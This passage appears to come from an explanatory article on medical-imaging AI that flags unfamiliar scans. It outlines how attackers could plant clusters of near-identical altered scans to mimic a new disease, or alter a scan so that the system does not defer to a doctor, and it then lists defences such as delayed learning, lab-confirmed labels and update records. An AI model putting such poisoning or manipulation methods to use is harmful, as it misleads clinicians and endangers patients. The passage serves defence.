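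An attacker may need few such inputs when real novelty is rare. In the earlier calculation, the detector found 60 truly new inputs among 10,000. An attacker who added 60 altered scans, all flagged, would match the number of real discoveries. If the scans were near copies of one another, they would form a tighter cluster than a real disease, which varies between patients. A check that admits only compact clusters would therefore favour the attack. Even if the model never learned from the altered scans, they would take up radiologists' time.

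Attackers could also target the decision to hand over, for example by altering a scan so that the system answers by itself. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on making learned deferral robust to such manipulation.

A delay between responding to an unfamiliar scan and learning from it gives the hospital time to check for mistakes and attacks. The hospital can require cases from several patients and more than one hospital, and take each diagnosis from a laboratory result instead of from whoever uploaded the scan. Engineers can then test the updated model on separate scans of the old and new diseases before doctors use it. If they record which scans went into each update, they can retrain the model without any that turn out to be fake or mislabelled.
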